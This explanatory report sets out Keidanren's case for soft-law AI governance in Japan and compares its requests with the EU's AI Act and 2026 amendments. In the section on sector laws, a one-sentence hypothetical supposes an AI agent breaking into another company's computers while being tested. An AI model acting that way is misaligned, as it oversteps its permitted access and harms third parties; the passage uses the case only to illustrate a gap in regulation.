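# Keidanren's case for soft-law AI governance in Japan

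## What is Keidanren, and what choice of AI rules is it arguing about?

Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, is the main association of large Japanese companies. Since at least 2020 it has argued that guidelines, each industry's existing laws and companies' own measures should govern artificial intelligence (AI), rather than one binding law for every use. The European Union passed such a law, the AI Act, in 2024. Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in 2025, has no penalties for companies.

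Jiji Press called Keidanren "Japan's biggest business lobby" in *Keidanren Proposes to Set Up IFI in Diet* (2026). Keidanren had 1,580 companies, 150 associations and 33 special members on 1 April 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2026* (2026). The associations are mostly national industry bodies and regional business federations. Keidanren was founded in August 1946 to help rebuild the economy after the war. In 2002 it merged with Nikkeiren, an employers' federation that had dealt with labour relations since 1948.

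Keidanren's chairman is Tsutsui Yoshinobu, of the insurer Nippon Life. Its vice-chairs in June 2026 included senior executives of NTT, Fujitsu, Sony and Toyota, as well as bankers, insurers and a shipping company's chairman. Its leaders therefore come from both companies that sell AI systems and companies that mostly buy them, which may be one reason Keidanren repeatedly discusses how AI providers and users should share responsibility in its papers to the EU. Smaller firms have their own organisations, including the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry, so a Keidanren paper does not represent the view of Japanese business as a whole.

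### From committee to minister

About seventy committees prepare Keidanren's positions and handle its work with particular countries. They plan their work a year at a time. Under the fiscal 2025 plans, *2025年度 政策委員会等活動計画* (2025), the tax committee, for example, was to study corporate taxation, write a proposal around September, and then press it on the government and the governing parties. The proposal came out on 16 September 2025.

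The committee on administrative reform starts from members' requests to change particular regulations. Keidanren collects these requests every year, and in December 2025 it gave the list to a cabinet minister, Kiuchi Minoru. The resulting changes can be small. For example, Keidanren credits this process with loosening a rule on how companies display the certification mark for radio equipment.

The AI Utilization Strategy Task Force, a group within Keidanren's Committee on Digital Economy, signed all three papers that Keidanren sent to the EU on European AI rules: *Comments on "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020), *Comments on Inception Impact Assessment* (2020) and *Opinions on the Proposed European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Keidanren publishes them among its policy proposals, so they represent its position, not just the task force's. By fiscal 2025, the Committee on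 Digital Economy was planning work on industrial data sharing and the personal information law. Other committees, responsible for industrial competitiveness, entertainment content and intellectual property, included AI in their plans, but Keidanren did not list a general law on AI as a task for any of them.

Keidanren's finished papers reach the government by several routes. Its leaders hand them to ministers in person, and its representatives speak at government expert meetings, such as those on the design of a new programme for migrant workers, according to Keidanren's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Most chairmen since the 2002 merger have also sat on major government councils. The first, Okuda Hiroshi, was a private-sector member of the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy.

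Tsutsui used that kind of access on 10 November 2025, when he submitted a list of priorities, *重要政策課題* (2025) ("Key Policy Issues"), to the government's growth strategy council. AI and semiconductors came first among the industries in which he wanted more domestic investment. Other Keidanren figures also sit on government councils. For example, the 2026 minutes of the council on digital administrative reform list Higashihara Toshiaki as both chairman of Hitachi and a vice-chair of Keidanren's board of councillors.

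Keidanren's written proposals can go straight into a government council's papers. In May 2025, five weeks after Keidanren published *Re:Genesis* (2025), a government expert panel on science policy included it among its reference documents. Keidanren says the government's science plan then reflected much of the proposal. But civil servants may have wanted many of the same things anyway, so it is hard to establish how much this access changes policy.

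Keidanren had no comparable seat in Brussels and sent written comments instead. It had a practical reason to comment, because the proposed Act could apply to a Japanese company that had never sold an AI system in Europe if people in the EU used what the system produced. Keidanren asked, for example, what obligations a company outside the EU would have for a video it made with AI.

### The terms of the argument

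Hard law consists of statutory rules that authorities or courts can enforce, such as a speed limit backed by fines. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and standards that organisations are under some pressure to follow but that carry no legal penalty of their own, such as official advice to rest every two hours on a long drive. A driver who ignores that advice breaks no law, though a haulage firm may still require it in its contracts. Keidanren has a soft-law code of its own, the Charter of Corporate Behavior, which it urges its member companies to follow.

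Horizontal regulation applies one set of rules to every sector. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, covers both a dentist's patient files and a supermarket's loyalty cards. Sector-specific rules cover one field, including the AI used in it. In September 2020, Keidanren gave the Commission the example of medical equipment and argued that the regulations on such equipment should deal with AI in a scanner, for instance.

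A risk-based approach imposes heavier obligations where the possible harm is greater. For example, in many countries anyone may ride a bicycle, but a car driver must pass a test and a heavy lorry driver must pass a harder one.

Agile governance, as Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has developed it over a series of reports, means setting goals, letting companies choose how to meet them, and revising the rules repeatedly as evidence comes in. METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025) describes a loop of six steps: analysing the surroundings and the risks, setting goals, designing the system, running it, evaluating it, and improving it. Companies, government and citizens all take part, and they repeat the loop quickly and continuously. METI contrasts this with a traditional model in which the government divides business up by industry, sets uniform and detailed duties,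 supervises, and punishes breaches.

One of METI's examples is a car with driver assistance. People tend to pay less attention when a machine does part of the work, so punishing an inattentive driver after a crash may do little to prevent the next one. A ministry cannot simply prescribe a safer design either, because nobody yet knows which design is best, and later research may find that a promising one does harm. Under agile governance, the authorities would set the goal of fewer crashes and the manufacturer would pick the design. The manufacturer would then use accident data to change the car, and the authorities would use it to change the rules.

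METI's version of agile governance relies on hard law as well as soft law. Its study group favours making developers pay for damage without proof of fault, but would exempt those who searched properly for risks and still could not have recognised the one that caused the damage. The group also discussed letting prosecutors postpone charges against companies that admit an offence, cooperate with the investigation and repair the harm. METI also cites Japan's statute on large digital platforms as support for the agile cycle. Under that statute, the economy minister reviews how the platforms operate, and the first review took place in December 2022.

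### Two separate choices

Whether AI rules are binding is a separate choice from whether they cover all AI or only one field, though arguments about regulation often conflate the two. The EU's AI Act is binding and applies across sectors, while medical equipment law is binding but covers one sector. The Japanese government's AI Guidelines for Business, of April 2024, apply across sectors and carry no penalties. A hospital association's code for diagnostic AI would be soft law for a single field.

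Both laws and voluntary guidelines can be risk-based. A law can require an outside inspection of the AI that controls a city's water supply and impose no duties on a spam filter, and a voluntary guideline can recommend the same treatment for each. People can therefore agree that duties should rise with risk and still disagree about whether there should be a law. In June 2020, Keidanren called a risk-based approach important and, in the same set of comments, asked for guidelines instead of regulations for the time being.

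Keidanren's position combines hard and soft law. It was content for medical equipment rules, which are hard law, to apply to AI, and it wanted soft law for whatever existing rules could not cover. "Soft-law governance" is therefore shorthand for avoiding a new general statute, and AI would still be subject to existing law.

The first choice mostly affects users' trust and companies' costs. The European Commission, the EU's executive, argued for binding rules on the grounds that users will trust AI more if they can enforce legal requirements in court than if they have to rely on voluntary commitments. Keidanren quoted this passage in its September 2020 reply. In the same document, the Commission conceded that companies may never develop some desirable systems if compliance is too expensive. Both effects are plausible, but the document Keidanren was answering was preliminary, and the full impact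 assessment was still to come.

The Commission worried about gaps in the scope of existing law. EU product safety law did not, in principle, explicitly cover stand-alone software, and it assumed that products stay the same after sale, whereas an AI system can keep changing. Gaps are also a problem with relying on sector rules, because a product that falls between two sectors may have no regulator. A horizontal law, on the other hand, can burden uses that threaten nobody, such as Keidanren's example of AI that optimises a factory's production or energy use.

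### The EU's road to the AI Act

The Commission began with a White Paper, a discussion document, on 19 February 2020. Later that year it published an options paper (formally an "inception impact assessment"). The options included a soft-law approach with no legislation, and binding requirements that would apply only to remote biometric identification (such as facial recognition), to high-risk AI, or to all AI. A further option combined these according to the level of risk. The Commission published its proposed Act in 2021, and the EU passed the final version in May 2024, according to Habuka's analysis of Japanese policy, *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025).

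The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of subliminal manipulation. It allows high-risk AI, such as safety components in the water or electricity supply, only if it meets detailed requirements and goes through a conformity assessment (a check before sale, by the provider or an outside body, that a product meets legal requirements). Certain other systems are subject to transparency rules, such as a duty to disclose that a video is artificial. For the remaining AI, the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which are a form of soft law.

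### Keidanren's AI papers, 2019 to 2026

Besides the three papers for the EU, Keidanren has written about AI for a Japanese audience. The main pair are *AI Utilization Strategy* (2019) and *AI Utilization Strategy II* (2023), which has a section on AI governance. Another 2023 title, *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs*, appears in the index *Policy Proposals Industrial Technology*. ("Society 5.0" is a Japanese policy term for a society that joins digital and physical systems to solve social problems; the SDGs are the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.)

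Keidanren's emphasis has more recently moved to industry and investment. It lists no paper on AI law among its publications from April 2025 to March 2026; the closest is a proposal on robots that use AI. The table omits *科学技術立国戦略* (2026), a long science and technology strategy published in May 2026, because it covers research and industrial policy as a whole.

| Date | Title | Addressee |
|---|---|---|
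| 19 February 2019 | *AI Utilization Strategy: For an AI-Ready Society* | None named |
| 10 June 2020 | *Comments on "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence: a European approach to excellence and trust"* | European Commission |
| 10 September 2020 | *Comments on Inception Impact Assessment* | European Commission |
| 2021 | *Opinions on the Proposed European Artificial Intelligence Act* | European Commission |
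| 2023 | *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs* | None named |
| 17 October 2023 | *AI Utilization Strategy II: For an AI-Powered Japan* | None named |
| 17 March 2026 | *わが国ロボット（AI+）戦略のあり方に関する提言* (proposal on Japan's robot and AI strategy) | None named |

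## What does Keidanren want instead of a general AI law, and why?

Keidanren wants existing sector laws to govern AI wherever they can, and guidelines to govern the rest. Companies would assess their own systems within a scheme run jointly by government and industry, and settle much of their liability by contract. New binding rules would come later, and only for serious risks. Keidanren gave most of its reasons in its June and September 2020 comments to the European Commission, and repeated many of them for a Japanese audience in 2023.

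The plan grew out of the 2019 strategy, in which Keidanren called for "trusted quality AI ecosystems", meaning practices that would give people reason to rely on AI. Companies would make clear what they use AI for, check the quality of their data, consider privacy and human rights from the design stage, and tell users how AI behaves. Keidanren acknowledged that AI's results were hard to explain and that AI performed poorly when faced with unknown events, so it also wanted better insurance for accidents. The strategy gave law a small part, asking companies to "explore legal frameworks with government and users". Keidanren advised companies to see the social side of AI, including ethics training and internal rules, as a competitive strength rather than a cost.

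### Regulating uses through sector laws

Keidanren told the Commission in June 2020 that "AI is simply a tool." It argued that risk comes from how people use AI and who those people are, rather than from the technology itself. The same kind of image-recognition software might sort cucumbers or look for tumours, but only a mistake about a tumour is likely to be fatal. Keidanren therefore wanted the Commission to define "high-risk applications" and "high-risk users" instead of high-risk AI.

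If the risk comes from how AI is used, the authority that already knows that use is well placed to regulate it, as with AI in medical equipment. Keidanren noted that sectors define risk and accountability differently, and proposed that each sector work out its own approach after basic principles had been set for all of them. In September it added that developers should not face overlapping rules and officials.

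This is a good argument for regulating uses, but a general law can do that too. The White Paper already proposed to identify high-risk AI partly by its sector and specific use. The Commission had therefore accepted much of Keidanren's premise, and the remaining dispute was whether to regulate dangerous uses through one statute or many.

Keidanren also made its own case less clear when it wrote in the September comments that existing rules "must not be extended to AI technology embedded in hardware", because developers might then have to answer for problems they had no direct part in. That would apply to the AI in a hospital scanner. Perhaps Keidanren meant that the scanner's maker should answer for it and the software supplier should not, but it did not explain. It did concede that existing safety rules had not anticipated AI and that closing the gap would take time.

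Sector laws are harder to apply to general-purpose models, because these models have no single use and so no obvious regulator. Suppose an AI agent broke into another company's computers while its developer was testing it, before any customer had used it. No sector's safety rules obviously cover such a test. A defender of Keidanren's view could reply that running a test is also a use, and that laws against computer intrusion apply to it, but those laws mostly take effect after the damage is done.

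A Japanese government working group has since tried to address this kind of risk. Its draft outline of November 2026 keeps existing laws and guidelines as the general rule and rejects a single law for all AI risks, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), a news report. But the group also wants binding safety duties for providers of AI capable enough to play a central part in serious harm, such as a cyberattack or biological terrorism. It would identify these providers partly by what their models can do, regardless of the customer's intended use, which departs from the idea that only uses carry risk.

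In its May 2026 science strategy, Keidanren itself questioned whether people should still think of technology only as a human tool. It wrote that generative AI, AI agents and AI in physical machines can technically take the place of human judgement and action, and suggested that people may need to see humans and AI as acting on each other. The passage is about dignity and the meaning of work, and Keidanren drew no conclusion from it about regulation.

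### Guidelines while definitions are unsettled

Keidanren's first argument for guidelines is that AI is hard to define. In June 2020 it complained that the European Commission's definition was broad enough to include ordinary information systems, and said that no precise definition was yet widely accepted. It also argued that AI was changing too fast for current standards to suit future systems. It concluded that it was "premature to define and regulate high-risk AI" and that the Commission should write guidelines first.

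Several of the examples are technical. The Commission was considering a duty to train AI on "sufficiently representative" data, and Keidanren replied that nobody could say what would count as sufficient. The Commission wanted reproducible results, but some systems use random numbers as they learn, so a later check may not give the same answer. A system that keeps learning after its sale may also develop errors its maker could not have ruled out in advance.

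Keidanren suggested softer versions of these requirements. Unbiased data would be recommended, not required, and developers could use biased data if they corrected for the bias another way, for example in the algorithm. Companies would have to detect attacks early and limit the damage, but would not have to guarantee total protection. The two sides were closer on protection from attacks than Keidanren implied, since the passage it was answering called for "all reasonable measures" to minimise harm.

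These are mostly objections to particular wording, and a guideline needs workable wording too. If nobody can define representative data, a recommendation to use it will be as vague as a duty to use it. But a mistake in a guideline does less harm, because a company can depart from bad advice without breaking the law, and officials can usually rewrite the advice faster than a parliament can amend a statute. That is a real advantage in a field that changes quickly, although it also leaves companies free to ignore good advice.

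Later events gave the argument from speed some support. ChatGPT did not exist when Keidanren wrote to the Commission, but by June 2023 Keidanren's *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs* (2023) said that ChatGPT could "fundamentally change the very nature of human society". A list of risky sectors and uses drawn up in 2020 would have been a poor fit for a chatbot that millions of people use for almost anything, but leaving each sector to regulate its own AI is a poor fit too.

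Keidanren left open the possibility of future regulation. Before any new rules, it wanted an analysis of the gaps in existing law, a thorough risk assessment, close dialogue with industry and pilot projects. The rules would then apply only to AI with "truly serious risks". Keidanren gave no date for this and no test for when the technology would be settled enough to regulate, so it could keep calling regulation "premature" indefinitely.

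### Replies to the EU's options

In September 2020, Keidanren went through the Commission's options for legislation in order. It did not reply to Option 2, a voluntary labelling scheme.

| The Commission's option | Keidanren's reply |
|---|---|
| 1. Soft law, with no EU legislation | Effective where existing rules cannot regulate AI; add a joint public-private scheme to evaluate companies' voluntary steps |
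| 2. A voluntary labelling scheme | None |
| 3a. Binding rules for remote biometric identification only | Settle the definitions first and write practical guidelines |
| 3b. Binding rules for high-risk AI | The criteria will be indispensable in future but are very hard to validate now; proceed step by step and use each sector's existing rules |
| 3c. Binding rules for all AI | "Inappropriate", because it would add costs for uses that pose no risk |
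| 4. A combination, according to risk | Choose soft law or existing regulation to suit each technology and sector |

Keidanren rejected outright only the law covering all AI. Its answer on high-risk AI was closer to "not yet", and it welcomed some of the Commission's aims. It said that a harmonised framework could reduce compliance costs and that companies benefit when their legal position is clear.

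Keidanren's reply on biometric identification is less convincing. In June it argued that facial recognition in public places could help with immigration, crime prevention and public health, and that uniform regulation should not prevent its use even where individual consent is impossible. In September it called corporate self-governance "particularly important for the protection of fundamental rights". But passers-by scanned by a camera are not the camera company's customers and cannot switch to a more careful supplier. Voluntary measures are weakest where the people at risk have no dealings with the company, and Keidanren did not say what would protect them.

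### Self-assessment within a joint scheme

The European Commission wanted a conformity assessment before high-risk AI went on sale. Keidanren replied in June 2020 that excessive checks would delay products, and that the authorities would struggle to carry them out because AI was advancing and skilled people were scarce. It asked the Commission to consider self-assessment by developers and service providers, and a scheme in which government and industry would jointly evaluate companies' own measures.

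Keidanren also wanted some flexibility for risky systems. The authorities could waive some or all of the requirements if a physical safety device removed the danger. For instance, a factory might keep an unpredictable robot arm inside a locked cage. Keidanren also proposed trial operation, under some oversight, for high-risk systems that performed extremely well.

Keidanren also worried about trade secrets. It did not want assessors to demand algorithms or details of training data without a clear reason, and it feared that an order to retrain a system inside the EU could force foreign companies to transfer technology. But it agreed that companies generally need to keep data for audits, and it did not oppose investigations after a system is in use, though it asked for clear rules on them.

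The shortage of assessors is a serious practical objection, but a joint scheme would need many of the same experts. It would save labour only if it examined companies' procedures and left most of the testing to them. Keidanren did not say who would run the scheme, whether a company could fail the assessment, or what would happen if it did. Self-assessment also does not require soft law. A statute can require providers to check their own products and penalise false declarations. Under the EU's AI Act, some providers of high-risk AI carry out their own conformity assessments.

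Keidanren hoped that the joint scheme would make AI more credible in the market. The Commission expected users to place more trust in requirements that they could enforce in court. Keidanren quoted that argument in September but responded by discussing lawsuits instead of trust. A model that learns after launch may behave in ways its supplier did not foresee, so Keidanren asked for clear terms that suppliers could follow. Suppliers have reason to worry about this, but Keidanren did not address whether users would trust a voluntary promise as much as a legal right. Elsewhere in the same comments, it called "legal underpinning" desirable for enhancing the credibility of AI products, which comes close to agreeing with the Commission. The Commission offered no evidence about users' behaviour in the passage that Keidanren quoted.

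A voluntary scheme also depends on companies' willingness to take part. The AI Promotion Act allows the Japanese government to investigate cases where AI has infringed people's rights, but it sets no penalty for refusing to help. The working group wrote in November 2026 that some businesses had not cooperated with an inquiry under the Act, 日本時事新聞 reported. This suggests that companies may not cooperate when officials most need information. The group did not name the businesses or the inquiry, so its statement is not evidence about Keidanren's members.

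### Shared responsibility and contracts

One company may train an AI model, another may build a service on it, and a third may use that service on its own customers. In June 2020 Keidanren asked the Commission to define each of these roles and the responsibilities that go with it. Keidanren thought that the recipients of a service should have obligations too, not only developers and service providers.

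Keidanren wanted to rely partly on contracts instead of a general AI law. In 2019 it recommended that the parties settle questions of liability mainly by agreement. In September 2020 it argued that legislation cannot sort out every right and obligation in advance, and that a contract can protect both the company's legal position and the user's safety. For example, a factory that buys a camera to spot faulty parts could agree with the supplier on who must retrain the system when the parts change, since the two firms know far more about that than a legislator does.

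But contracts bind only the people who make them. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software usually has no contract with the software's developer, and neither does a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot. They need some general law of liability or discrimination. Even between companies, a small buyer may have to accept whatever terms a large supplier offers.

In its 2023 strategy, Keidanren wrote that if a few enterprises came to dominate AI development or the platforms on which people use AI, it would be necessary to prevent them from abusing a superior bargaining position. This is in slight tension with Keidanren's reliance on free contracts, but it makes that reliance more defensible. Keidanren did not specify whether existing competition law would be enough.

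In both of its 2023 papers, Keidanren asked the "entire AI ecosystem" to share the work of governance. In June it said this included ordinary users, who should improve their understanding of AI, and in October it warned against excessive demands on developers and service providers. METI's study group, by contrast, prefers liability without proof of fault.

Keidanren has not yet settled who should pay when AI causes harm. In May 2026 it listed the question among the problems that AI raises in medicine and care. It said responsibility for an accident or a wrong diagnosis might lie with the staff, the hospital, the manufacturer or the provider of the algorithm, but it did not propose how to divide that responsibility.

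### Counting the benefits that rules prevent

In June 2020, Keidanren asked the European Commission to consider both the harm AI products might do and the benefits that would be lost if they were never made. It feared that developers would abandon any field the law labelled high-risk, and that society would lose whatever AI might have achieved there. In September, Keidanren added that companies might launch their products late in Europe, or not at all, which would hurt European users and the competitiveness of European firms.

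Keidanren therefore concluded that new rules should be the minimum necessary. It applied the same reasoning to human oversight, which can slow a system down. It thought the law should not require human oversight where an AI system's checks on itself had proved less biased or more accurate than a person's.

The principle is sound. If a tool finds cancers that doctors miss, a year's delay harms patients, even though nobody can identify them. Its weight depends on how large the losses are, and Keidanren offered very little evidence of that. The two 2020 papers and the 2023 strategy give no figures for lost investment or delayed launches, and they name no product that a company withheld.

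Keidanren's closest thing to evidence is a remark in its September comments that worries about proving full compliance had "undermined many business negotiations" with governments and companies, but it gave no figures or examples. The complaint was also about unclear rules, which a clearer statute might fix as well as having no statute would. Keidanren repeatedly asked for "legal stability and predictability". Guidelines do not always provide these, because a company that follows one may still be unsure whether a court will find that the company took enough care.

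A full account would also include the accidents that rules prevent and any extra sales from greater trust. In 2019 Keidanren itself advised treating the social side of AI as a competitive strength, which suggests that some safeguards pay for themselves, though it did not try to work out which ones.

### What changed in 2023

In *AI Utilization Strategy II*, a response to generative AI, Keidanren kept its preference for soft law and voluntary efforts, and added social norms and market principles as ways to govern AI. It also asked the government to make its guidelines for businesses specific and predictable.

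The most noticeable change is Keidanren's statement that uses of AI that affect human life, human rights or the nature of society need "to be appropriately regulated", while other uses should not face excessive restrictions. In 2020, it had thought it too early even to define high-risk AI. On its face, the change moves Keidanren towards the EU's position.

The Japanese wording is milder. Keidanren's Japanese summary, *AI活用戦略 Ⅱ* (2023), uses the word 規律 (*kiritsu*), which means discipline or a set of rules and can include rules that companies set for themselves. The usual word for government regulation is 規制 (*kisei*). In this sentence, Keidanren accepts that some uses need control, but it does not list those uses or say who should write the rules, so it does not commit itself to a statute.

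Keidanren asked for clearer guidance, with more examples, on Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which lets developers train AI on protected works without permission unless this would unreasonably harm the owner. It also wanted rights holders to receive appropriate profits without placing excessive burdens on the businesses that use their works.

Keidanren put more weight on keeping Japan's rules consistent with those of other countries. In 2023 it could treat this aim as compatible with soft law, and it warned that some countries might restrict AI too much. But the working group has since cited binding duties in California and the EU among its reasons for proposing some in Japan, so consistency is now a reason for Keidanren to accept a few hard rules.

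The 2023 strategy remains current. Keidanren's *生成AI等を用いたリーガルテックサービスの普及促進について* (January 2026), a presentation to a government working group about legal technology, listed it first among the proposals that make up the federation's basic thinking on AI.

### Agile governance and frontier models

METI had named its own model "agile governance" by 2021 (METI, 2022). Keidanren does not use the term in its 2020 comments, its two 2023 papers or its May 2026 strategy. In October 2023, it asked for "a flexible system of governance" that could respond to rapid changes in technology. It had called for a "clear and agile blueprint" that June, but the blueprint was a plan for using AI.

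The two approaches have much in common. Keidanren wants companies to choose their own methods, and in September 2020 it called for continuous investigation, discussion and improvement by everyone involved. METI's model goes further by combining flexible rules with changes to penalties and liability. Keidanren's papers cover flexibility in much more detail than what should happen to a company that misuses it.

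None of these papers contains a proposal for regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. When Keidanren discussed large foundational models in 2023, it mostly worried that Japan had fallen behind in developing them. Its 2026 request for "guardrail" rules, which would list what is forbidden and allow everything else, concerned robots that use AI.

In the May 2026 strategy, Keidanren said that Japan should consider legally binding rules for research that alters human embryos or gives viruses new abilities, because of public anxiety and the risk of accidents and misuse. It did not suggest such rules for AI models that could help someone misuse the same biology.

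## How does its position differ from the EU's AI Act?

Keidanren had earlier asked the EU for guidelines in place of a law. After the Commission published its proposed AI Act in April 2021, Keidanren asked instead for a narrower and clearer law, with guidelines to explain it, in a reply dated 6 August. It wrote that the proposal shared the aims of Keidanren's own plan for trusted AI. It objected mainly to the definitions, which it thought vague enough to discourage investment in Europe.

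Keidanren commented on the draft AI Act article by article. In October 2021 it gave Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications a shorter version that focused on five requests. It wanted clearer limits on the ban on live facial recognition by the police, narrower definitions of prohibited and high-risk AI, and guidance on trade-offs between risks. It also wanted an exemption for providers that had checked carefully for risks, and fines that fitted the offence. The shorter version left out Keidanren's objection to handing over source code, although that was one of the firmest objections in the full reply.

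The EU changed the draft a good deal before passing it in 2024. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Some of the changes match what Keidanren asked for. But many companies, governments and campaigners wanted changes to the same articles, so a match is not evidence that Keidanren caused the change.

### Prohibited and high-risk AI

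The draft Act banned AI that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort someone's behaviour harmfully. One example in Keidanren's slides is a system that picks the best inaudible sound for keeping lorry drivers at the wheel longer. Keidanren wanted the ban to cover only deliberate use, so that a game or an advert with an accidental subliminal effect would stay legal. The adopted Act moved away from Keidanren's position, because Article 5 covers techniques that have either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour. But the ban applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so it is unlikely to affect most games and adverts.

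Under the EU's Act, an AI system can count as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it has a use that the Act lists as sensitive. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives sorting job applications and scoring exams as examples. Keidanren asked the EU to leave out systems whose risk to human rights was low enough, and Article 6 of the adopted Act has a similar exemption. A provider can treat a system with a listed use as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. The provider must write down its reasons and register the system, and it cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people.

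Keidanren also complained to the Commission in 2021 that it was unclear what counted as a "safety component" of a product. It asked, for example, about home cameras that work as fire detectors or baby monitors. The EU passed the Act without fixing this. In 2026 Parliament and the Council conceded roughly the same point, that the definition was too unclear for providers to apply and might make too many systems high-risk.

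Keidanren also asked for no excessive extra rules in fields that already had good outside certification, such as medical devices. The 2026 amendments partly meet this request by requiring the Commission to specify, by August 2027, which of the AI Act's duties can be limited where a product law already gives equal or better protection.

### Data and human oversight

The draft Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete". Keidanren asked for realistic, verifiable duties. This was reasonable, since nobody can show that a collection of ten million photographs contains no mistakes. Article 10 of the adopted Act requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible", which is clearly closer to what Keidanren requested.

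Keidanren wanted the EU to drop the requirement to consider where people will use a system. It argued that the requirement would make it harder to learn from globally uniform data, and that sorting people by local characteristics could itself create bias. The second argument is reasonable for data about people, but weaker for something like a driving system trained in Japan, which would have to handle traffic on the other side of the road in Germany. The adopted Act keeps the requirement, to the extent that it is relevant to the system's purpose.

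Keidanren repeated its 2020 requests for exemptions from human oversight where an AI system had proved better than a human checker, or where an independent safety mechanism had removed the danger. The adopted Act includes neither exemption. Under Article 14, however, oversight should be in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and setting, so a provider could argue for lighter oversight.

Keidanren's case is better for some kinds of oversight than for others. If a system reads X-rays more accurately than a doctor, requiring the doctor to approve every result could make the results worse. But a system that is more accurate on average can still fail badly on an unusual case, so someone must be able to notice the failure and switch the system off.

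### Repeat checks and source code

Companies often update AI systems, and Keidanren argued that regular conformity assessments would overburden the assessors. It also wanted a clearer definition of the "substantial modification" that triggers a new assessment. The EU improved the definition in the adopted Act, which excludes changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment, so a system can keep learning within limits set in advance.

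Some regular checks remain, however. When an outside body certifies a system, the certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed uses, and extending it requires a reassessment. Many providers will never need such a certificate, because most of the listed uses require only self-assessment.

The draft let the authorities see a high-risk system's source code if they needed it to judge whether the system complied. Keidanren wanted them to ask the company for an explanation first, and to avoid source code altogether. It said the code was central to a company's competitiveness and that contracts or security might prevent disclosure. It also cited the Japan-EU Economic Partnership Agreement, which it said "clearly prohibits demands for access to source code".

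The adopted Act partly accommodates Keidanren's position on source code. Under Article 74, authorities can demand source code only after they have tried testing and auditing with the provider's data and documents and found that insufficient. In 2026 the EU gave the same power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises certain AI systems directly.

Keidanren did not discuss whether the trade agreement makes any exception for safety inspections, so its legal argument is incomplete. The EU-Japan Business Round Table, a joint body of European and Japanese companies, seems less sure that the agreement settles the matter. Its *日・EU 両政府への提言* (2026) ("Recommendations to the governments of Japan and the EU") asked the two sides to keep negotiating until the agreement included a ban on compulsory access to source code and algorithms. The request may be partly about algorithms, which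 Keidanren's argument did not mention.

### Fines and the duties of users

Keidanren wanted fines to depend on the type of offence, how much the company gained and whether it acted maliciously. Article 99 of the adopted Act requires authorities to consider all three, whereas the draft's list of factors included neither gain nor intent. The maximum fine for prohibited practices rose from €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, to €35 million or 7%. For most other breaches, it fell from €20 million or 4% to €15 million or 3%. Breaches of the training data rules moved from the higher group to the lower one, which halved their maximum fine.

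Keidanren's remaining complaint was that the draft put too much responsibility on providers and too little on users, a term that in the Act mostly means organisations that use AI in their work. It asked for a clear ban on using a system for anything but its intended purpose. Article 26 of the adopted Act comes fairly close to this, since users of high-risk AI must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A user that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. The original provider does not have to help the user meet them if it had clearly ruled out such a change.

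The EU did not accept Keidanren's idea that a provider could warn users against misuse and then leave them responsible for it. The AI Act's newest prohibition shows why that would be a bad general rule. It covers AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider violates it, even without intending such images, if they are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Under Keidanren's proposal, the provider of an image generator might have escaped responsibility by warning users not to make them.

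| | Keidanren | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Prefers guidelines and existing law; by 2021, asked for any new law to be the necessary minimum | Binding, with voluntary codes for low-risk AI |
| Scope | Particular uses, sector by sector | All sectors, plus general-purpose models |
| Who classifies risk | Providers, with advice from a specialist body and a public list of past decisions | The law sets the categories; providers apply them and authorities can disagree |
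| Timing of checks | Self-assessment; no regular reassessment; investigation if suspicions arise | Before sale, after a substantial modification, and monitoring during use |
| Penalties | In proportion to the offence, the gain and the intent | Similar factors, with a maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover |

Despite the contrast in the first row, both positions impose heavier duties where the risk is greater and leave much of the detail to industry. The Act sets broad requirements, and European standards bodies write the technical standards through committees that include company experts. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the matching requirement. Keidanren also wanted industry to have seats on the board that helps apply the Act. The EU gave those seats to its member states and put industry on a separate advisory forum.

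### What applies in December 2026

According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Keidanren was right to warn in 2021 that companies would need explanations and guidelines before the rules took effect.

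The EU responded by postponing the duties for high-risk AI. Duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027, while duties for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The Official Journal published the amendments on 24 July, and they took effect three days later, six days before the original deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

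A Japanese company selling AI in Europe today therefore has no high-risk duties under the Act, but several other parts already apply:

- **Prohibited practices.** Eight bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on sexual images, began on 2 December 2026.
- **Transparency.** Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and new generative systems must mark their output as artificial. Systems already on sale before then had until 2 December to start marking.
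- **Staff training.** Providers and users must take steps to help their staff understand AI. They no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge.
- **General-purpose models.** Since August 2025, providers have had to document their models and have a copyright policy. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

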